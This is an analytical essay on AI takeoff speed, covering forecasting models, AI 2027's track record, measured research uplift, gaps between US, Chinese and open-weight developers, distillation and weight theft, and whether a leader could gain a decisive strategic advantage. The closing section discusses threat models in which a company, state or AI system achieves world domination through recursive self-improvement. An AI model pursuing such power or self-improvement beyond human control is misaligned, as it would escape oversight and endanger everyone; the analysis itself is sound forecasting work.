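In the takeoff model behind AI 2027, progress accelerated much faster. The model measured progress by how much AI speeds up software research, and each doubling of that speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months, and the tenth takes about a week. A week is too short for a company to train a large new model, so the final doublings could happen only if the AIs doing the research got better without one. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its newer takeoff model so that software improvements take effect only after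 a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The AI Futures Model

That newer model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, covers the whole path from today's coding agents to superintelligence in five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI software research, with research taste that matches the top human researcher's |
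| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Surpass the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Surpass the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

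When the project's forecasters write "AGI", they mean TED-AI, which is a higher bar than matching skilled humans.

The model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the task length at which the forecaster thinks AI could replace the coders. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the chance that later doublings of the horizon come more easily. The required task length is a guess. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, cut his from three years of human work to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

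How long it takes to get from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good AI's research taste already is when it takes over the coding. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of compute for them. Further gains then have to come from research taste, which means choosing better experiments and learning more from each.

After that, AI's taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, it improves slightly too slowly. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, and ten doublings that began at six months would take 13 years. But in 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter. Growing compute shortens the takeoff in both cases, so some takeoffs that software could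 not sustain alone still finish within a few years.

Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. He personally estimated 30% and 60%. By February 2026, his median for this takeoff was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about one (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). The model suggests that a takeoff of a year or two is a serious possibility, but its output depends heavily on guesses about research taste, which nobody has measured for long.

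### Software, chip design and chip production

Lifland raised the estimated odds of a takeoff within three years mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. AI could help design better chips and build more of them, but both take longer to affect AI progress than better software, which a company can use in its next training run.

A better chip design helps a company only once factories have made the chips and the company has installed them. Suppose the company doubles its stock of chips every year, and AI designs a chip that is twice as fast. Even if the factories switched to it immediately, after a year the company would have only 1.5 times the computing power it would have had with the old design. Raising production takes even longer, because it requires new factories, power supplies and data centres. Lifland nevertheless thinks automating hardware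 might make a substantial difference within a year.

These feedback loops therefore matter little if software takes AI to superintelligence in six months, but a great deal if it would otherwise take five years. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, accounted for this in his August 2026 forecast by capping each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped, with equal probability. He also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulations to allow for sequential steps that the model leaves out.

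### Forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI might take decades, and that probability is spread across many years. Many news reports took the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Alexander, who wrote much of the story, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

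The table shows how the medians have moved since then, with Kokotajlo's date first and Lifland's second. The AGI medians up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | AGI (TED-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | — | 2028 / 2031 |
| November 2025 | — | 2030 / 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 / early 2032 | December 2030 / January 2035 |
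| April 2026 | mid-2028 / mid-2030 | about 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | November 2027 / January 2030 | — |
| November 2026 | — | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The forecasts got later during 2025 partly because the group found mistakes in its own work. With Lifland's settings, the December model predicted a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2031. The most similar version of the old model had predicted one in January 2027. About two years of the difference arose because partly automated research had a smaller effect in the December model. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and had overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

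The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, as METR's trend steepened and coding agents became much more useful. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of dating the Automated Coder that don't depend on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, and its simplest version is

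time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that in August AI already made coders 2 times as fast, that the amount by which this speedup exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the speedup in August was only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months.

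All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is modest evidence, since he chose the inputs to each method by judgement. Other members of the group used the same methods and reached different conclusions. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

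In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their predictions in AI 2027. They found that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

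AI 2027, published in April 2025, had the takeoff beginning 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They raised the 65% to about 75% after more data came in. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. The group also counted one of the scenario's mid-2026 predictions as a clear miss, because there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects and made acquiring compute a top priority.

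This is a good record for such a specific scenario, though the forecasters graded themselves. It is better evidence about revenue and benchmarks than about takeoff, which depends on how much AI helps research. By that measure, progress in August was well behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In a harsher comparison, Naam calculates that the AI 2027 scenario implies time horizons at 80% success that are 111 times as long as OpenAI's models achieve on the company's own work, and 114 times as long as Google's.

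### The November update

METR assessed Anthropic and found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this finding in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Their reconstruction of AI 2027 reaches that speed only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario in August but about five months ahead of it by November.

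The group's own model had made this look very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of any forecaster's, it had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. In December, the group had lowered its estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up progress, which delayed its forecasts more than any other correction. METR's finding suggests that the group lowered this estimate too much. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

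They then used six methods to estimate the arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they define as an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
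| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence. At least four use Anthropic's data, including its staff's reports of their own productivity. The fourth method also assumes that each ECI point now brings a larger percentage gain in uplift than earlier points did, but Anthropic's uplift figures, discussed earlier, show little sign of that.

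The February date is the most fragile. METR's finding was so improbable under the original model that filtering the simulations to match it discards at least 96% of them under Kokotajlo's settings, keeping those in which automation is unusually powerful. That is appropriate if AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, but if Anthropic was mainly catching up with OpenAI, or if its compute for experiments grew unusually fast, the filter keeps the wrong simulations. The forecast also moves later if the simulations have to match an estimated AI speed-up of 1.2 in May, because many of those that reach 1.7 by November are improving faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

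Taking everything into account, all the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply a short takeoff. Someone who gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 65% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance would expect TED-AI to follow by the end of that year in about three quarters of the cases where the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived.

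### Christiano in 2026 and the replies

In November 2026, Christiano, who argued for continuous takeoff in 2018, told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term concern is that automation is rapidly raising the quality and quantity of the labour going into AI research.

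Christiano hasn't necessarily given up his earlier view. Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described a similar world in 2016. Progress can be continuous and still go from useful agents to superintelligence in a year. But by the 2018 economic test, this would probably count as a fast takeoff, because world output is not yet close to doubling in four years.

Christiano's estimate is only one in three. Cotra calls her own calculation of superintelligence within a year a naive extrapolation that holds only if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

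In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) says he thinks people have reacted too strongly to METR's report. He had largely endorsed its findings in an earlier explainer, but he now doubts that AI made Anthropic's researchers close to seven times as fast. By his calculation, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of staff or 30% of compute, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3 times. That would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

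This comparison, in turn, probably understates AI's help. OpenAI asked what its researchers would give up to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3. His other argument is harder to answer. He expects faster growth in experiment compute, the rival explanation discussed earlier, to account for about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI's help does. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no increase in AI's help.

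Davidson's view falls between Tadepalli's and the AI Futures Project's. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic's acceleration counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without extra compute. It doesn't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. On that view, automated research would still bring superintelligence sooner, but it would take years of fast progress instead of a few months of accelerating progress. Naam is more sceptical than Davidson and thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself.

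Tadepalli's most important objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every other field. METR measured AI's contribution to AI research, and its report has no evidence about how quickly that step would happen. The AI Futures Model estimates general ability from research ability, using a conversion that the AI Futures Project itself calls very rough. People who expect a longer takeoff often think the need for data from outside AI research, on work that no program can grade, will limit progress. Better learning algorithms might reduce the data needed, but a company could also automate its research in 2027 and then spend years learning how its models perform in hospitals, factories and courts.

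## Does self-improvement widen the leader's advantage or help rivals catch up?

Several companies are close to the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2026, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Most takeoff forecasts, however, follow one leading developer or treat the whole field as a single unit.

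Google was close behind. Epoch AI reports that in October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first. Lee reports 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so published scores for the same model can differ by two points. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points represent less than two months of progress.

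The ranking also depends on the subject. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 points but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) found a similar split on 206 tasks from 11 fields, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Much of AI research is programming, so the company with the best general model may not speed up its research the most.

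The company in first place has also changed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's scores at the end of 2025 with 154 points, and Google then fell behind. This is weak evidence against the idea that self-improvement already lets a leader pull away, but for much of that time AI helped researchers far less than it does now.

### Gaps in months and in scores

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. So are Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. The table combines the figures above with those from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and its comparisons of open and closed models and of China and the United States.

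| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers, ECI | October 2026 | about 2 points, or under 2 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January–May 2026 | 8 points, or 4 months |
| Chinese and US models, ECI | since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |

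At the usual rate of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal a lag of nearly seven months, but the measured lag was four months. The frontier must have advanced faster than usual in early 2026, so the amount of time a score gap represents depends on when it is measured.

Irregular releases make it hard to measure how many months one side is behind the other. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 136.4 four months earlier, and o1 had reached 142.3 one month earlier. R1 was either one month or four months behind, depending on which model you compare it with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides' scores and measure the distance between the curves, though this can hide a sudden catch-up.

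Between releases, a follower also falls a month further behind every month. Alibaba's Qwen3 was only about three months behind in July 2025. No Chinese model clearly beat its score before the end of the year, when the gap had grown to more than eight months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new method, then rivals work out the method and train on the leader's outputs.

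News reports often give the gap between the US and China as a percentage of a score, which can make it seem to be vanishing. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 10–15% over the year to mid-2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the shortfall at about 3%. Fortune's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Stanford's AI Index, also based on scores.

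These percentage gaps can shrink without the follower catching up. Suppose a leader scores 95% on a test and a follower, one year behind, scores 88%. A year later the leader scores 98% and the follower 95%. The gap has shrunk from seven points to three, but the follower is still a year behind.

Chinese developers have nevertheless made progress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with R1.

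By late November the outlook had worsened again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Public benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that, compared with private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are.

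All of these comparisons cover released models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that AI companies use more powerful models internally. The gap between releases can therefore be smaller or larger than the gap between the companies. If a leader uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower waits only one month, a four-month gap between releases means the leader is seven months ahead. If both wait equally long, the measured gap is correct. Nobody outside the companies knows how these delays compare.

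### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five largest US developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column gives each developer's share of the sum of the five median estimates.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
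| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

No developer has a commanding share of AI compute, and the largest stock belongs to Google, DeepMind's parent company. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. DeepMind uses less than a third of that. Google rents much of the rest to other firms or uses it elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). If Google decided that reaching AGI first mattered more than its cloud business, it could increase DeepMind's compute much faster than a rival could build new data centres.

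Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total in two ways. Counting chips, including smuggled ones and those Chinese companies rent abroad, gives 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while adding up the compute that China's AI services need gives 2.8 million. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together used slightly more than either figure at the end of 2025.

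China's developers also divide their compute among many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Having more companies gives a country more chances of a breakthrough but leaves each company with fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

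That handicap will probably last for some years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less money for chips even when chips are for sale. Smuggling has helped, bringing in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate, which would be about a third of China's total.

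### The arithmetic of a six-month lead

Suppose a follower always has the algorithmic efficiency the leader had six months earlier. The lag never changes, but the efficiency advantage it gives the leader depends on the shape of growth. The table shows the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's, using the earlier growth formulas and assuming the leader's efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

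| Elasticity | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (slowing) | 1.78 | 1.44 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| 1.0 (exponential) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1.2 (accelerating) | 1.61 | 1.80 | 2.16 | 3.05 | 7.6 |

With exponential growth, the ratio between leader and follower stays at 1.65. With slowing growth, the follower nearly catches up in capability while remaining six months behind. With accelerating growth, the same six months become a large advantage. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 2.7 times the effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points. By that estimate, the lead after four years is worth about one point if growth slows, three if it is exponential and 13 if it accelerates. Thirteen points is nearly a year of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

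Self-improvement therefore widens the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's without limit only if the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Weaker feedback can still widen the ratio once. For example, if AI's help doubles the exponential growth rate and progress then holds steady at the new rate, the ratio for a six-month lead rises from 1.65 to 2.7. The pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, so a rival that stayed six months behind, even if it followed the same path, would soon face a larger capability gap than before.

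Real followers don't have to take the same path at the same speed. If a follower moves along it *k* times as fast as the leader, then

time to catch up = lag / (k − 1)

A follower that is six months behind and 25% faster catches up in two years, and one that is 10% faster takes five. This holds for all three shapes of growth, because both companies pass through the same stages. Acceleration doesn't protect a leader from a faster rival, but it makes being behind matter more until the rival catches up. In the accelerating case, the formula reaches infinity at year five, so a follower that is 10% faster would catch up too late for it to matter.

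More compute is the most obvious way to make faster progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation of labour uplift, a developer with the same labour needs 56% more experiment compute to improve algorithms 25% faster. Differences of that size are common among the largest US developers.

Compute for research is what counts, and a leader with many customers has to use some of its compute to serve them. OpenAI's roughly even split between research and customers in 2025 would leave it around 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Anthropic could have matched that by giving research 73% of its smaller total. But customers also pay for the next chips, so turning them away helps only in a short race. SpaceX instead rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which gives more compute to rivals of its own AI developer.

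A leader can also keep its best model internal. Its researchers then have a better assistant than anyone else has, and rivals can't use the model for their own research or train on its answers. Epoch AI expects that the frontier companies' ability to run more of the best AIs will matter much more over the next few years, and thinks it could widen the gap even if relative compute stayed the same. But withholding a model means giving up sales, which is expensive when two competitors can offer something similar within a couple of months.

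### What rivals can learn, buy or steal

The follower in the table learns nothing from the leader, but real followers benefit from spillovers, which are advances by one developer that raise another's capability or research speed. Epoch AI examined whether spillovers could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Spillovers narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. If a published method makes both three times as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

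Sometimes knowing that something works is enough for a follower to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1.

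Large developers also learn from small ones, especially when the small ones publish. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them from paying for their own research.

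Staff who change employers take methods with them, which can also help either the leader or its rivals. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, but the richest companies can usually outbid the rest. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. If AI agents take over most research, hiring from the leading company may also help rivals less, because fewer people there will know in detail how its models work.

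Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, favours followers much more clearly, since a leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil R1.

How much ability distillation transfers depends on the size of the new model and on the subject. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, one with 7 billion scores 49.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. But on the MATH benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 92.8%, close to R1's 97.3%. Math scores alone would therefore greatly overstate how much ability distillation transfers.

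Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. If the factor is three, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a disadvantage of more than threefold. Distillation also helps a follower approach the model it copies but not overtake it, and the follower still seems to need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings.

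Theft would be a faster way to catch up. Lifland and colleagues write that China could probably steal the training recipe for any Superhuman AI Researcher that a company builds soon, and perhaps its weights too. A thief with the weights would have the leader's model immediately, without training it, but would need chips to run it and do research with it. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier example of automated research, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would progress at a quarter of the leader's pace. It would fall nine months further behind each year unless it stole again. A stolen recipe would stay useful for longer, because the thief could apply it to its own later models, but using it takes training compute and time.

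Followers also gain from waiting. By MIRI's catch-up estimates, once a model first reaches a given score, the compute needed to match it falls 16- to 60-fold per year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore match today's best score in seven to ten months without buying more chips. Similarly, if effective compute at the frontier grows 26-fold per year, a follower with all of the leader's methods and a tenth of its training compute stays about eight and a half months behind.

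Both results are close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. The comparison is rough because the tenfold gap is in spending, and the gap in training compute may be smaller. But it suggests that methods spread fairly quickly and that followers lag mostly because they have fewer chips.

If that is right, faster progress at the frontier doesn't necessarily leave followers further behind. Suppose methods keep spreading and the follower always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. If progress doubles in speed, the follower's lag in reaching each milestone falls from eight and a half months to just over four.

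If copying instead takes a fixed time, such as six months, accelerating growth keeps increasing the leader's advantage. To keep the ratio at 1.61 in the accelerating example, the follower would have to cut its lag to about five weeks by the fourth year, which is less time than it takes to train a large model. Spillovers can thus limit the leader's advantage as long as rivals copy about as fast as the leader invents, but with strong enough acceleration, rivals would eventually be unable to keep up.

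A company can slow copying by no longer publishing its methods, and it can prevent distillation of a model by not releasing it. But it can't keep staff from leaving with what they know, and state-backed theft is much harder to stop. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest it still expects rivals to learn a good deal from what it reveals.

### Feedback shared between developers

Spillovers can also speed up the whole field. Burtsev extends his reproduction number, R, to several developers by adding the benefit each gets from the others' improvements.

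Suppose two developers would each have an R of 0.7 alone. An improvement of size 1 at either one would then lead to further gains of 0.7, 0.49 and so on. Now suppose each improvement also leads to one 0.4 times as large at the other developer. The next table shows what happens when only the leader makes the first improvement.

| Cycle | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Total | Leader's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
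| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.03 |

The total multiplies by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in each cycle, so the two companies together amplify their progress, although neither could do so alone. The same feedback shrinks the leader's edge, which multiplies by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 in each cycle and soon disappears.

Even a company that could sustain an acceleration alone might not pull away. If each company's own R is 1.1 and the transfer is 0.2, the leader's edge is multiplied by 0.9 and fades slowly. If R is 1.3 and the transfer is the same, the edge is multiplied by 1.1 and grows. The edge from a single improvement lasts only if R exceeds 1 by more than the transfer, but a company with more chips would keep making new improvements.

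For the pair to cross the threshold, the leader also has to learn from the follower. When the two companies have the same R of their own, their joint number is

joint R = own R + √(transfer to the follower × transfer to the leader)

If the follower copies everything and the leader learns nothing from the follower, the joint R stays at 0.7. If the transfer to the follower is 0.4, the transfer back to the leader must be at least 0.225 for the joint R to reach 1. So secrecy at either company could stop an acceleration that open exchange would sustain.

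Burtsev also simulated three kinds of competition. In the first, closed laboratories exchange little, and the leader begins with an R of exactly 1. In the second, an open field, every developer has an R below 1 but shares a lot. In the third, rival blocs put in more effort, exchange less and take longer to absorb each other's advances. The times are years from 2026.

| Scenario | Research effort | First AGI | First superintelligence | Interval |
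|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open field | 0.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global race | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The settings are illustrative, and Burtsev chose the starting pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, much later than many forecasters now expect, so only the comparison between scenarios is informative. The global race reaches AGI soonest because its developers put in the most effort. The open field starts with a third less effort than the race but goes from AGI to superintelligence faster than the others. Stronger internal feedback steadily widens the leader's advantage only among the closed laboratories.

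### Who arrives first

If developers keep learning from one another, AGI would probably come sooner, but it would be harder to predict which of them would build it. A small lead is easily lost to a failed training run or a late data centre. If each company's arrival date had a standard deviation of six months, and the companies' delays were independent, a leader expected to arrive two months before its only rival would arrive first 59% of the time. With an expected lead of seven months, it would arrive first 80% of the time.

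Against ten followers, each expected seven months later, the leader would arrive first only about 38% of the time. That is a good reason to take the Chinese developers Gul describes seriously as a group, even if none of them looks like a threat by itself. But ten Chinese developers would not have independent delays, because they depend on much the same supply of chips. Tighter export controls could hold them all back at once, and a single stolen recipe could help them all if they shared it.

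## Could an early lead become decisive, and would others let it?

Reaching AGI first matters much more if the winner can then stop everyone else from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed that possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). A company, a state or an AI system could hold such an advantage without ever using it.

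Bostrom's argument needs three premises:

- Takeoff takes less time than the gap between the leading project and the next one, so the leader finishes before anyone else starts.
- The leader keeps its advance, because rivals can't copy, steal or sabotage it in time.
- Much better AI brings military, economic or political power over everyone else.

### A takeoff shorter than the gap

The leading US developers are about two months apart, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If takeoff lasted a year, a US rival would start its own ten months before the leader finished, and a Chinese rival would start five months before. Bostrom's premise that the leader finishes takeoff before any rival starts would hold only if takeoff took less than two months, which is faster than nearly all forecasters expect.

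A leader might still dominate a rival whose takeoff has already begun. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because a lead of a few months would then amount to more progress. Nobody knows how large a gap in capability the winner would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a single level of AI that beats every level below it. In their example, a leader might have to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. To be 15 levels ahead with a two-month lead, it would have to gain a level every four days, which is too fast if each level requires training a new large model.

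### One project against the world

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one project could get that far ahead. Thousands of blog readers followed the debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky's case began with feedback. His post *hard takeoff* compares two investors who own the same bond. One spends the interest every year, so the total interest grows in a straight line, y = m × t. The other reinvests it, which gives

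dy/dt = m × y

and exponential growth. People who improve AI resemble the first investor, because their discoveries leave their own brains unchanged. An AI that improves itself resembles the second. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to run away, since only a narrow range of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. Sotala, in *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, describes an early program that stalled. Eurisko rewrote its own rules of thumb, including its rules for rewriting rules, until it could find no more useful changes.

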